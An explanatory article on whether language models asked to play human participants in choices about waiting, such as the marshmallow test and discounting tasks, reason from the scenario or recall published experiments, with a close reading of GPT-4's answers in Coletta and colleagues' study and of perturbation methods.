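# Do language models that simulate human choices about waiting reason, or recall published experiments?

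## What is intertemporal choice, and why might a model already know the answer?

An intertemporal choice is a decision that trades off costs and benefits occurring at different times (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002, *Time Discounting and Time Preference*). Many decisions about money and health are of this kind. In laboratory experiments, participants usually choose between a small reward soon and a larger one later. Since about 2022, researchers have also given such choices to large language models, which are programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to predict how a passage continues, and have instructed them to answer as a human participant would. The answers often look human, but they are hard to interpret because the models' training text also contains the experiments and their results.

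### Discounting and the reversal of preference

Suppose someone is selling an old bicycle. One buyer offers to pay $50 today, and another offers to pay $60 in ten days. The $50 is the smaller-sooner option and the $60 is the larger-later option. Both buyers are certain to pay, so only the delay counts against the $60. A discounting model converts each offer into a present value, V, and predicts that the seller will take the offer with the higher V.

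Standard economic theory uses an exponential formula:

V = A × e^(−kD)

A is the amount of the reward, D is the delay before it arrives, e is the mathematical constant 2.718…, and k is the discount rate, a number that fixes how fast the reward loses value with delay. The main rival is the hyperbolic formula, with the same symbols:

V = A / (1 + kD)

A higher k means less patience in either formula. Under the hyperbolic formula with k = 0.05 per day, $50 today is worth 50 and $60 in ten days is worth 60 / 1.5 = 40, so the seller takes the $50. If both offers move 100 days into the future, the amounts and the ten-day gap stay the same, but the $50 is now worth 50 / 6 = 8.33 and the $60 is worth 60 / 6.5 = 9.23, so the seller plans to wait for the $60. The seller keeps to this plan until the $50 is 30 days away, when both offers are worth 20. After that, the seller prefers the $50 and abandons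 the plan.

Exponential discounting with a single rate k cannot produce this reversal. If the smaller reward is t days away and the larger one t + 10 days away, the value of the larger divided by the value of the smaller is 1.2 × e^(−10k), because the terms containing t cancel. Whatever t is, the seller prefers the $60 if k is below about 0.018 per day and the $50 if k is above that. *Basic Behavioral Processes Involved in Procrastination* notes that an exponential model can produce the reversal if the smaller-sooner reward has a higher k than the larger-later one, but the model then has two free parameters, while the hyperbola needs only one.

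Exponential and hyperbolic discounting differ in the proportion of value a reward loses per unit of time. *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* gives this proportion as a constant k under exponential discounting and as k/(1 + kD), where D is the delay, under hyperbolic discounting. With k = 0.05, the hyperbolic loss is 5 percent a day for a reward due now and about 0.8 percent a day for a reward 100 days off. Under hyperbolic discounting, ten extra days therefore matter much more when they start today than when they start in three months.

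A third formula, quasi-hyperbolic or beta-delta discounting, gets a similar result by singling out the present. Coletta, Dwarakanath and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-driven Imitation of Subrational Behavior*, use it to describe students who put off a report. For a single reward it comes to:

V = A if the reward is immediate, and V = β × δ^D × A if it is delayed

The long-run discount factor δ (delta) lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks the reward by the same proportion for each unit of delay, as in exponential discounting. The factor β (beta), also between 0 and 1, applies once to everything that is not immediate. A β below 1 represents present bias, the extra weight people put on what happens now, which makes them reverse their earlier plans. The table applies all three formulas to the bicycle, with illustrative parameter values.

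| Formula | $50 now | $60 in 10 days | $50 in 100 days | $60 in 110 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, k = 0.05 | 50 | 36.39 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.05 | 50 | 40 | 8.33 | 9.23 |
| Quasi-hyperbolic, β = 0.7, δ = 0.999 | 50 | 41.58 | 31.67 | 37.62 |

*It will be worth it, in the end* notes that the hyperbolic and quasi-hyperbolic models both predict a reversal when both rewards are delayed by the same amount, but they differ on when it happens. The hyperbolic seller above switches with 30 days still to go, whereas the quasi-hyperbolic seller switches only when the $50 is available immediately.

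Impatience and inconsistency are thus separate properties. An exponential discounter with a high k is very impatient but never reverses a preference. A test of whether a language model imitates human choices about waiting needs to measure both, since a model could reproduce the impatience but not the reversals.

### The marshmallow experiment

The best-known study of waiting used snacks rather than money, and the original snacks were cookies and pretzels, not marshmallows. Mischel and Ebbesen (1970), in *Attention in Delay of Gratification*, tested 16 boys and 16 girls from the Bing Nursery School at Stanford University, aged from three years six months to five years eight months, with a median age of four and a half. Each child sat at a table with two animal cookies and five pretzels under an opaque cake tin, and said which snack was nicer. The experimenter then explained that he had to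 leave the room, sometimes for a long time. A child who sat still until he came back on his own would get the preferred snack. A child could call him back at once by eating a small piece of pretzel left on the table as a signal, but would then get only the other snack.

The experimenter returned after 15 minutes if the child had not called him, but the children did not know about this limit. Eight children waited with both snacks in view, eight with neither, eight with only the preferred snack and eight with only the less preferred one.

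Children in Mischel and Ebbesen's experiment waited longest when they could see neither snack, averaging 11.29 minutes, and six of the eight lasted the full 15. Mischel and Ebbesen had expected these children to give up soonest, because they thought the sight of the delayed reward would help children wait. Children who could see both snacks waited 1.03 minutes on average, and none lasted the full 15. With one snack in view, the averages were 4.87 minutes for the preferred snack and 5.72 minutes for the other, too close to count as a difference. Some of the successful children covered their eyes, sang or invented games, and one fell asleep, so Mischel and Ebbesen suggested that waiting depends on turning attention away from the reward.

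Eight children per condition is very few, and waiting times varied widely within conditions. But a partial repeat with 24 more children, who rang a desk bell instead of eating a pretzel, found a smaller gap in the same direction, with waits of 8.9 minutes when the snacks were out of sight and 3.09 minutes when both were in view. Mischel and Ebbesen concluded that delay of gratification is not an ability that a child either has or lacks, since most of the children could wait under the right conditions.

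The experiment later became famous for nearly the reverse idea, that how long a child waits predicts how well they do later in life. A 1972 study by Mischel, Ebbesen and Antonette Zeiss introduced marshmallows, and follow-ups of the Stanford children reported that those who had waited longer did better as adolescents. In 2016, *Enabling Delay of Gratification Behavior in Those Not So Predisposed* opened by calling it "a now well-known finding" that a four-year-old who resists the marshmallow goes on to have better SAT scores, health and marriage.

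Watts and colleagues then tested the link in 2018 with a larger sample. Barragan-Jason, Atance and colleagues (2019) report in *Revisiting the Marshmallow Test* that Watts and colleagues found weaker correlations than earlier work had suggested, and that these disappeared once the analysis accounted for the children's early social environment and demographic background.

The retellings also simplified the procedure. Coletta and colleagues describe a child who can eat one marshmallow now or earn an additional one by waiting, usually for 15 minutes, and they give the ages of the 1970 children as three to eight. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, likewise offer one unit of reward now or two later. The simplified story is probably far more common in models' training text than the original paper. A model may therefore have learned that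 "the marshmallow test" offers one treat now or two later and has a moral about willpower, without learning about the cake tin.

### Asking a model to play the participant

*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method as a prompt with three parts: a description of the person to imitate, a stimulus (such as a short story or a pair of offers), and a question for that person to answer. The description is called the persona, and a model answering such a prompt is called a simulated participant. For example, Coletta and colleagues told OpenAI's GPT-4 that it was Janice, a child aged two or five, described an offer of candy, and asked it to complete a sentence beginning "Janice decides to".

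A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Repeating the same prompt can therefore give different answers, and a researcher can treat a hundred repetitions as a hundred responses. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022) created simulated participants by varying a surname and a title such as Ms. or Mr. When only a few answers were possible, they read the probability of each directly from the model instead of sampling.

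Personas can change a model's answers a good deal. In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023, since revised), Horton, Filippas and Manning gave GPT-4 six political outlooks, from socialist to libertarian, and asked whether a shop acts fairly when it raises the price of snow shovels after a storm. They collected 100 answers for each outlook at each of four price rises. The left-wing personas judged the rises unfair, while the conservative and libertarian ones were more tolerant.

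Researchers are drawn to simulation mostly for practical reasons. Horton and colleagues ran their experiments in minutes for a trivial sum, and they recommend simulation for trying out wordings, exploring many versions of a design and estimating how many human participants a real study will need. A model also has no memory of earlier prompts unless the researcher supplies it, so the researcher can give the same simulated person every version of a question without revealing the manipulation. Coletta and colleagues value simulation because it gives them access to behavior in very specific settings that is expensive or impossible to collect from people. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) puts simulation to a more modest use, examining the models' written reasoning to check whether different demographic groups would understand a question in the same way before any human answers it.

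Some evidence suggests that the method works. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) cites large replication efforts in which GPT-4 reproduced 73 to 81 percent of the main effects in published psychology experiments, and 46 to 63 percent of the interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. The simulated effects were often larger than the human ones, and some appeared where the original study had found none. These rates are impressive, but because the experiments were published, the model may have read about them.

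### Why a famous experiment is an awkward test

Horton and colleagues say that language models have learned from most, if not all, published social science. Aher and colleagues had already argued that a simulation should use no earlier data from the experiment it simulates, because the model may otherwise simply repeat those data. They concede that this rule is hard to enforce on a model that another organization has trained on a massive body of text. Such overlap between test material and training text is usually called training leakage.

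*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) considers another classic, Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which actors give an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line and about a third of real participants go along. If a model goes along too, it may be generally susceptible to social pressure, it may have recognized the experiment and produced what a participant is supposed to do, or it may be reproducing memorized response statistics. The same ambiguity arises when a model simulating a five-year-old takes the marshmallow.

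However, an experiment's presence in the training text does not prove that a model uses it. Horton and colleagues gave several models a set of well-known games in which one player divides money. The games were almost certainly in the training data, yet without personas the models chose quite differently from the human participants. This is good evidence that models do not always repeat what they have read. It is little help in judging cases where model and human answers agree, which are the cases that tempt researchers to trust a simulation.

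### Recall, script knowledge and reasoning from the scenario

A human-looking answer has three possible explanations. The first is recall, in which the model produces the answer because the experiment and its result were in the training text. For example, a model is recalling if it has six of eight simulated children wait when the snacks are hidden because Mischel and Ebbesen reported that number. One sign of recall is an effect that disappears when the surface of the task changes. Bose told Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, that it was in a replication of Asch's conformity experiment and gave it an agreeable persona. The model followed the wrong majority in 46.2 percent of trials with the textbook lines and in 3.8 percent when strings of invented symbols replaced them. Recall fits this drop well, but the model also made more errors on the symbols when it worked alone, so the two tasks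 were not equally hard.

Script knowledge is looser, in that the model knows what a type of experiment is supposed to show without remembering a particular text. For waiting, the script might be that small children take the treat right away, or that people want their money now. Bose found a probable case in a framing experiment, which describes the same outcomes once as gains and once as losses and measures how far people's preference for the safe option shifts. When the prompt named the experiment, the shift in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B was 0.619 on the textbook story and 0.787 on an invented one. If the model had been recalling the textbook figure, the textbook story should have produced the larger shift. Bose therefore rules out that narrow form of recall but not an abstract script, which the model might follow more freely when it has no remembered number to match. Bose compared only one pair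 of stories, so the increase may not be general.

Script knowledge is harder to detect than recall because a model can still use it when the details of an experiment change. Horton and colleagues replaced the snow shovels with other goods, such as bread before a holiday and sunscreen before a heatwave, and the right-wing personas still tended to find the price rises fairer. That makes memory of the snow-shovel study an unlikely explanation. But much ordinary text links socialists with hostility to profiteering, and a model that had learned only this stereotype would pass the same test.

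Reasoning from the scenario means giving answers that depend sensibly on the rewards, the delays and the person described. For example, fewer simulated children should hold out if the wait grows from 15 minutes to two days, and more should if the later reward grows from two sweets to twenty. The term covers only how answers vary with the scenario, whatever goes on inside the model. Horton and colleagues illustrate the difference between recall and reasoning with two economics students. The weaker student has memorized that both players defect in the prisoner's dilemma and writes this whenever the game comes up. The better student has learned what an equilibrium is and can find one in a game with different payoffs.

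Schröder and colleagues give an example of a model failing to reason from the scenario. In one item from a set of moral judgments, a person cuts off a local elder's beard "to shame him". Human participants gave this an average of −2.94, on a scale where negative numbers mean immoral. GPT-4o-mini gave it −3.90, which was severe but seemed reasonable. When the researchers changed one letter, so that the phrase read "to shave him", the human average rose to 0.48, but the model's rating rose only to −3.82.

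These explanations can combine in a single answer. A model playing a small child might recall that the usual wait is 15 minutes, draw on the script that small children are impatient, and take from the prompt that this wait is two hours. The answer "She takes the candy" could come from any mix of the three, so researchers use perturbed versions, which are known experiments with one or more features changed so that the published result no longer supplies the answer.

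None of the three guarantees a match with real people. Perfect recall of the 1970 study would reproduce the behavior of 32 children from one university nursery school, who may not resemble children elsewhere or today. A script can exaggerate, which might account for some of the oversized effects in the GPT-4 replications. Reasoning can miss by being more accurate than people are. When Aher and colleagues asked simulated participants for obscure quantities, most of those played by the newer GPT models gave exactly the right answer, even for the melting point of aluminum. A simulated bicycle seller with the same habit would reason soundly that $60 instead of $50 is a 20 percent return in ten days and would wait every time, but many real sellers don't.

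## What did GPT-4 do when the marshmallow test was changed?

In February 2024, Coletta and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 was reasoning about the marshmallow test or had memorized old results. After GPT-4 gave plausible answers as a simulated child, they changed the prompt in four ways. This check appears in an appendix to a paper about building software agents that make human mistakes, which the usual training methods rarely produce. To build the agents, they had GPT-4 write sample decisions for imaginary people in four tasks, including the marshmallow test, and trained a small neural network to imitate those decisions.

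### Janice at four ages

An ordinary learning agent simulates a child poorly. When Coletta and colleagues gave such an agent one point per candy, it learned to wait every time. Lowering its discount factor made it take the candy at once, but nobody knows which discount factor matches a two-year-old. With a language model, a researcher can write the child's age into the prompt.

The researchers told GPT-4 that it was Janice, a child aged two, three, four or five, who could have one candy now or two candies after two hours. GPT-4 had to continue a sentence beginning "Janice decides to". A second version of the prompt shortened the wait to 15 minutes. The researchers collected ten answers from gpt-4-0613 for each combination of age and wait. They cut each answer off after five tokens (words or pieces of words), which left room for a choice but not for a reason.

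| Janice's age | Share waiting, two hours | Share waiting, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The paper's list of raw answers seems to include only one, not two, in which the two-year-old waits at 15 minutes, but the pattern is the same either way.

With only ten answers per cell, the estimates are imprecise. The 95 percent interval for the true rate of waiting is about 6 to 51 percent when two answers out of ten are "wait", and about 72 to 100 percent when all ten are. The effect of age is still clear, since the two-hour answers go from no waits at age two to ten at age four. The evidence that GPT-4 responded to the length of the wait comes almost entirely from the answers for the three-year-old. If the delay made no difference, a gap as large as two waits against eight would occur about one time in forty. At ages four and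 five every answer was already "wait", so a shorter delay could not raise the rate.

The rates also depend on a setting called temperature, which controls how strongly the software favors likely words. Coletta and colleagues set it to 0.5, which amounts to squaring each word's probability and rescaling the results to add up to one. If the choice depended on a single word with two candidates, a model that gave "wait" a probability of two thirds would produce it 80 percent of the time, and one that gave it 90 percent would produce it almost 99 percent of the time. Ten identical answers can therefore come from a model that gave the other answer a fair probability, and they do not mean that GPT-4 estimated that all four-year-olds wait.

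### How Janice compares with real children

Coletta and colleagues suggest that these answers may reconstruct the 1970 experiment, but misreport the children's ages, and the study included no two-year-olds like Janice.

The experiment does not supply the age trend either. Mischel and Ebbesen compared children who could and could not see the snacks, and did not report waiting times by age. Coletta and colleagues say their own results agree with Mischel and Ebbesen's remark that the capacity to wait seems to develop markedly at about age three to four. That remark comes from the introduction, where Mischel and Ebbesen use preliminary observations to explain why they recruited such young children.

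Only ten of the 32 children in 1970 lasted the full 15 minutes. In each group of eight, the number ranged from none to six, depending on which snacks were in view. The Janice prompt does not mention whether the candy is in view, so it is unclear which figure GPT-4 should have matched, though none of them is 100 percent.

Children tested more recently do not all wait either. In *Varieties of trust in preschoolers' learning and practical decisions*, four-year-olds waited an average of 644 seconds out of a possible 900, and three-year-olds waited 457. Two of the three conditions involved failed commitments, which shortened the wait, but children in the third still averaged only 734 seconds. GPT-4 correctly has older children waiting longer, but it leaves out the variation among children of the same age.

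Coletta and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's patience at 15 minutes may reflect a change in children's preferences since 1970. *Cohort Effects in Children's Delay of Gratification*, by Carlson, Shoda and colleagues, gives some support for such a change. It found that children in the 2000s waited about two minutes longer on average than children in the 1960s, but two extra minutes would hardly make every four-year-old wait.

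The two tasks also measure different things. *Waiting for the better reward* distinguishes delay choice tasks from delay maintenance tasks and classes the marshmallow test as a maintenance task, in which a child has to keep waiting while free to stop. The children who could see both snacks in 1970 waited about a minute on average, so "decides to wait" might have described many of them at the start. GPT-4's answer ends at the decision, so it doesn't show whether Janice would have kept waiting.

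Even without the changed prompts, all this weakens the case that GPT-4 was recalling the published result. Its answers look more like they came from a general script in which toddlers grab the candy and older children wait.

### Four changes to the offer

The changed prompts are all about Janice at age five, who waited two hours in all ten of the original answers. For each changed prompt, the paper gives one example answer, long enough to include a reason.

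In one prompt, the reward for waiting two hours was two bitter melons instead of two candies. GPT-4 had Janice take the candy, because she "doesn't really like bitter melons" and wanted something sweet. Coletta and colleagues read this as a sign of reasoning, since a model that repeated the known result would have had her wait. The answer is evidence against blind repetition, but it didn't require weighing the reward against the delay. It required only the information that children like sweets, because a child who prefers candy to bitter melons gets the better reward by taking the earlier one, whatever her discount rate.

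Another prompt kept the candies but extended the wait to two years. GPT-4 had Janice take one candy now, since two years "seemed like a very long time for a five-year-old". Coletta and colleagues again read this as reasoning. The answer is sensible, but almost any text about small children would lead a model to it. A child may also refuse to wait for reasons other than discounting. Nisan and Koriat (1977) describe a theory in which delay can also lower a child's confidence that the reward will arrive, and a child has reason to doubt a promise of candy in two years.

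GPT-4 did less well on the remaining prompts. In one, Janice disliked bitter tastes and could have one bitter melon now or two in two hours. GPT-4 had her wait in the hope that somebody would trade the melons for something sweet. Coletta and colleagues call this a hallucination, meaning that the model made something up. It did make up the trading partner, but it had also made up Janice's dislike of bitter melons in the earlier prompt, which did not mention her tastes, and there they credited it with reasoning. Without a standard fixed in advance, whether an invented detail is called reasoning or hallucination can easily depend on whether the choice looks right.

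The discounting formula gives their criticism a better basis. Suppose Janice has to eat whatever she receives, so a melon is worth −1 to her. Two melons after a delay D are then worth −2/(1 + kD), so waiting for them is better than eating one now only if kD is greater than 1. Waiting for two candies is better only if kD is less than 1. If the same k applies to treats and nuisances, a child patient enough to wait two hours for candy should eat the single melon now. GPT-4's Janice waits in both cases, which makes sense only if she can trade the melons.

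Finally, Janice could have one candy now or two in two months. GPT-4 answered that she would wait patiently because she loves candies and two are better than one. Coletta and colleagues attribute this to language models' difficulty with numerical values. That explanation fits the result loosely at best, because the number was 2 in every case and only the unit changed, from hours to months to years.

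The answers about candy are consistent with one another. If two candies are worth twice as much as one, Janice should wait whenever k is below 1/D. Waiting two months, or 60 days, requires a k below about 0.017 per day, and refusing to wait two years requires a k above about 0.0014. With any k between those values, she would also wait two hours. But that would make her extraordinarily patient for a five-year-old. The bicycle seller, with a k of 0.05, would value two candies in two months at half a candy now and take the one on offer. At three, Janice usually refused to wait two hours, which requires a k above 12 per day. Her discount rate would have to fall by a factor of more than 700 in two years, which is hard to believe of any child.

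### How much the changed answers can support

Coletta and colleagues conclude that the two refusals "may indicate" reasoning. Even that is generous, because a single answer to a prompt doesn't show how often GPT-4 would refuse. GPT-4 chose to wait all ten times on the original prompt, but its true waiting rate could be as low as 72 percent, and at that rate it would refuse more than one time in four with no change to the prompt. GPT-4 probably didn't refuse a two-year wait by chance, but ten answers to each changed prompt would have settled the question at almost no cost. Coletta and colleagues also write that GPT-4 "sometimes" reasons poorly about the length of the wait, which suggests that it gave different answers at other times.

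The printed reasons are weaker evidence than they seem of why GPT-4 made its choices. A language model writes from left to right, and in each example the choice comes before the explanation. GPT-4 had already written that Janice would take the candy when it added the remark about bitter melons. The remark may reflect whatever led to the choice, or it may be a plausible justification added afterward.

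All four answers fit a simple rule that a five-year-old waits unless the later reward is obviously worse or the wait is absurdly long. A model could follow this rule using script knowledge and a little common sense, without weighing amounts against delays. GPT-4's answers to the changed prompts are therefore evidence against the crudest kind of recall, but not against the use of script knowledge.

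A gambling task in the same paper is more informative because it changes one quantity in steps and reports rates. GPT-4 played a person who had just lost a $5 bet and could risk another $5 to win it back. It accepted the second bet ten times out of ten when the chance of winning was 50 or 40 percent, six times at 30 percent, and never at 20 or 10 percent. Coletta and colleagues devised this game themselves, so GPT-4 probably had no exact published result to recall, although the general finding that people take risks to recover losses is famous. There are no comparable data for Janice at five. Her waits jump from two hours to two months to two years, and the paper prints one answer for each of the longer delays.

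No rerun of the Janice prompts on models from 2025 or 2026 appears to have been published. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026) cites the earlier work and notes that it lacked temporal and social analyses, but uses a new minute-by-minute design and does not repeat the prompts. The results above therefore concern one version of GPT-4, and a current model might well refuse the two-month wait.

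### The student and the film schedule

Coletta and colleagues also tested a procrastination task, and again changed a feature of it. In the task, a student has four days to submit a report and must miss one day's film to write it. The films get better every day. GPT-4 played students with a grade point average (GPA) of 1, 3 or 4.5 and completed a sentence saying which day the student writes the report. It did this ten times for each GPA.

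The scenario comes from *Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999), which used it to show how present bias causes procrastination. Coletta and colleagues value the four films at 1, 2, 4 and 7, and the finished report at 14. A student without present bias writes the report on day 1, when the film they miss is worth the least.

Now suppose β is 0.4 and δ is 1, so everything in the future counts for 40 percent of its value, however far off it is. The reward arrives later whichever day the student chooses, so it doesn't affect the choice. The student compares the full cost of writing today with 40 percent of the cost of writing on a later day.

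| Day | Cost of writing today | Cost of writing tomorrow, as felt today | Cost of writing on day 4, as felt today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 4 | 2.8 | 2.8 |

A student who does not foresee the bias plans on each of the first three days to write the report the next day, because waiting seems to mean a smaller loss. The student ends up writing on day 4 and missing the best film. A student who foresees the bias works backward. On day 3 this student would put the report off until day 4, so the choice on day 2 is between a loss of 2 now and a loss on day 4 that feels like 2.8. The student therefore writes on day 2. Knowing this on day 1, the student can see the first film, because the loss from writing on day 2 feels like 0.8, which is less than the loss of 1 from writing on day 1.

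GPT-4 was given a different problem. Its prompt includes no costs, reward or β, only the information that the films get better. GPT-4 also had to name a single day, whereas O'Donoghue and Rabin's student decides each day whether to write or wait. Both kinds of biased student would name day 2 if asked on day 1 for a plan, but they differ in what they eventually do. A single answer may describe either the plan or the outcome.

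With the four-day deadline, GPT-4 chose day 1 more often as the GPA rose. Coletta and colleagues compare this with a 1986 study of 379 undergraduates, in which students who procrastinated more had lower grades. But the prompt also describes GPA as a measure of a student's commitment to academic work. GPT-4 could have produced the pattern from that description, without recalling the study or reasoning about the films.

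They then extended the deadline to ten days. Students with higher GPAs were still less likely to leave the report until the last day, but they were no longer more likely to write it on the first. Most answers fell in the middle. Coletta and colleagues suggest that language models reason poorly over longer periods, and that a GPA of 4.5 may be rare in the training data. The second suggestion is hard to reconcile with the claim that the models reason, because the answer would depend on how often a number appeared in text.

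The theory does not predict the middle days either. For the longer deadline, Coletta and colleagues use costs that begin 1, 3, 6 and 10 and rise to 55. With β still at 0.4, writing on day 1 costs 1 and leaving it until day 2 feels like 1.2, so the student writes immediately, whether or not they foresee the bias. Extending the deadline under these costs should therefore have eliminated procrastination, but GPT-4 never saw the costs, so its failure to follow them is weak evidence about its reasoning.

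### Is memorization harmless?

Coletta and colleagues argue that memorization "is not a limitation" for their purposes. They reason that if a language model is a computational model of people, remembering what people did helps it behave as people do.

For some uses this is right. Another of their tasks was the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. When GPT-4 played the second player as an ordinary human, it accepted $2 two times out of ten, $3 nine times out of ten, and $4 or more every time. This matches published findings that people often reject offers below $3. Someone who needs a software agent to play this game as those participants did needn't care whether GPT-4 remembered the findings. A table copied from the original studies would work just as well if the figures are correct and the new situation matches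 the old one.

The good match for the ordinary Jerry did not hold after a small change to the persona. When the prompt described Jerry as someone who cares a lot about fairness, GPT-4 accepted an even split only four times out of ten. It always accepted the full $10 and rejected every other offer. Coletta and colleagues found it surprising that he always took the full $10. Refusing most even splits is just as strange for a man who cares about fairness, and neither result could be predicted from the earlier match.

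The argument also fails when the match is used as evidence for the method. Coletta and colleagues replicate established findings "to gain confidence" in their framework, but if GPT-4 remembered those findings, a match shows only that it remembered them. Such a test should examine their premise that a language model is a computational model of people. Much of the appeal of simulation is also that it can be used where human data are lacking, and GPT-4 may have no result to remember there. They acknowledge that it is unclear whether anyone can trust GPT-4's answers in unfamiliar scenarios, such as those with children of different ages from those in the marshmallow experiment. Their main results include one such child, two-year-old Janice.

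## What can a changed experiment distinguish?

In GPT-4's simulation, five-year-old Janice refused to wait two hours for bitter melons, and several accounts of how the model works would predict that answer. A changed experiment can help distinguish two accounts only if they predict different answers to it, so researchers need to work out each account's predictions before changing the experiment.

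### Four explanations and their predictions

Recall and script knowledge can both produce a human-looking answer. A model may also apply general knowledge to the scenario, such as that children like sweets and that two years is a long time. This counts as reasoning from the scenario, but to simulate children faithfully, the model would also have to correctly predict how many of them give up.

The model may instead be following cues in the prompt's wording about which answer the researcher seems to expect. Psychologists call such cues demand characteristics and usually avoid them by hiding a study's exact purpose from participants. *LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable* (2025) points out that a language model may recognize a test anyway and adapt its answers.

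The table applies the four explanations to a five-year-old who can have one marshmallow now or two after 15 minutes.

| Explanation | Same offer in new words | Wait of two days | Later reward is bitter melons | Prompt names the marshmallow test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Published result disappears if the model no longer recognizes the text | Published result stays if the model still recognizes the text | Published result stays if the model still recognizes the text | Published result appears more often |
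| Script knowledge | No change | Little change | Little change | Textbook effect grows, even with new content |
| General knowledge | No change | Fewer children wait | Almost no child waits | No change |
| Obedience to cues | Answer follows any loaded words | Answer changes if the delay looks like the point of the test | Answer changes if the melons look like a trick | Answer moves toward whatever the name suggests |

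### Changing the words or changing the problem

If a model is recalling published experiments, its answers should change too little when researchers alter the offer and too much when they alter only the wording. Testing for recall therefore requires both kinds of change. Most of the evidence on how well such tests work comes from puzzles.

Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *A Peek into Token Bias*, changed only the wording of problems that test for the conjunction fallacy. People commit this fallacy when they judge that Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate, is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The researchers gave each model one worked example and then a new problem of the same type. In half of the prompts, the person in the worked example was called Bob instead of Linda, which should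 make no difference to the model's answer.

The researchers compared the two prompts on 500 problems and counted only those that a model solved with one prompt but not the other. If the name in the example is irrelevant, the counts for the two prompts should be roughly equal. GPT-4 Turbo solved 110 problems only with Linda in the example and 13 only with Bob. For GPT-4o, the name made no detectable difference (14 with Linda, 18 with Bob), but it did when the prompt also called for step-by-step reasoning (64 with Linda, 22 with Bob).

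Keeping the words but changing the problem tests for the opposite error. In a familiar riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, because Friday is his horse's name. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed the second "Friday" to "Monday", so the answer is simply that Monday is three days after Friday. They altered 30 riddles in this way and gave both versions to nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Accuracy was 84.9 percent on the originals and 50.7 percent on the altered riddles. In about nine out of ten errors on the altered riddles, the model answered as if there were still a trick.

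A model that looks for a trick could be recalling a particular riddle or following a general script about riddles. To separate these, Fascendini and colleagues tested each model's memory of a riddle by giving it the first 40 percent and asking it to continue word for word. A model that remembered a riddle better was more likely to solve it and less likely to solve its altered version. A general script would not easily explain why performance fell most on the riddles a model remembered best. The tested models answered without extended reasoning, so the size of the drop may not carry over to the many current models that reason first.

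Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, found the same error in logic puzzles. They wrote 149 altered versions of 25 classic puzzles and tested eleven models. The models were nearly perfect on the originals but often gave the old solution to the altered puzzle. Prompts that made the models reason in a more structured way helped, but the models still did worse on the altered puzzles than on the originals.

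Unlike a puzzle, such as which day comes three days after Friday, a choice about waiting has no correct answer. Without human data, a researcher can't work out how many five-year-olds would wait two days for a second marshmallow, and can predict only the direction of a change.

Few studies of simulated participants make even this kind of check. An early exception was Aher and colleagues, who wrote a new obedience scenario in case Stanley Milgram's famous experiment was in the training text. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 53 studies comparing models with people, only one of which tested the models on new scenarios.

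### A likelihood example

How much a single answer should count depends on how probable each explanation made it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model recalling the published experiment would repeat the familiar ending and have the simulated child wait for the bitter melons 90 percent of the time. Suppose also that a model using general knowledge, or one faithfully simulating children, would have the child wait only 5 percent of the time.

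The child refuses. The probability of this answer was 0.10 under recall and 0.95 under general knowledge, so the refusal multiplies the odds of general knowledge against recall by 0.95 / 0.10 = 9.5. This factor is called the likelihood ratio. It is also 9.5 for faithful simulation against recall. The refusal doesn't help distinguish general knowledge from faithful simulation, because their likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.95 = 1.

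A researcher who first gave each of the three explanations a probability of one third should now give recall 5 percent and the other two 47.5 percent each. If the child had waited, the probability of recall would have risen to 90 percent.

A refusal to wait is weaker evidence of general knowledge if script knowledge also makes it likely. Suppose the script is that older children usually wait, and the melons only partly weaken that expectation, so the probability of waiting is 0.40 and of refusing is 0.60. The probability of refusing under general knowledge is 0.95. The ratio is then 0.95 / 0.60, or about 1.6, so a refusal is hardly any evidence for general knowledge over script knowledge.

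Repeating the prompt helps distinguish explanations only if they predict different answers. Ten refusals to wait in a row would multiply the odds against recall by 9.5 to the tenth power, or about six billion, but would not help distinguish general knowledge from faithful simulation. The six billion also overstates the evidence against recall, because it assumes that a model relying on recall would choose to wait exactly 90 percent of the time on this prompt. Such a model might instead wait every time on most prompts and never on this one. One answer to each of ten changed versions of the experiment would therefore be better evidence than ten answers to the same version.

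A researcher can separate general knowledge from faithful simulation only with an offer for which the two would give different results. Suppose that, for two marshmallows after 15 minutes, a simulation based on general knowledge would have 95 percent of four-year-olds wait, while a faithful one would match the true figure of 60 percent. If six out of ten simulated children wait, that result is about 260 times as likely under faithful simulation as under general knowledge. But the figure of 60 percent would have to come from real children.

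### What an unchanged answer can mean

If a model gives the same answer after the experiment is changed, it may be repeating a memorized answer, or it may have reasoned correctly that the change doesn't affect the choice. The bicycle seller with a k of 0.05 takes $50 today over $60 in ten days, and still takes the $50 if the wait for the $60 grows to 100 days. A model that has only memorized that people take the money now would also choose the $50 in both cases.

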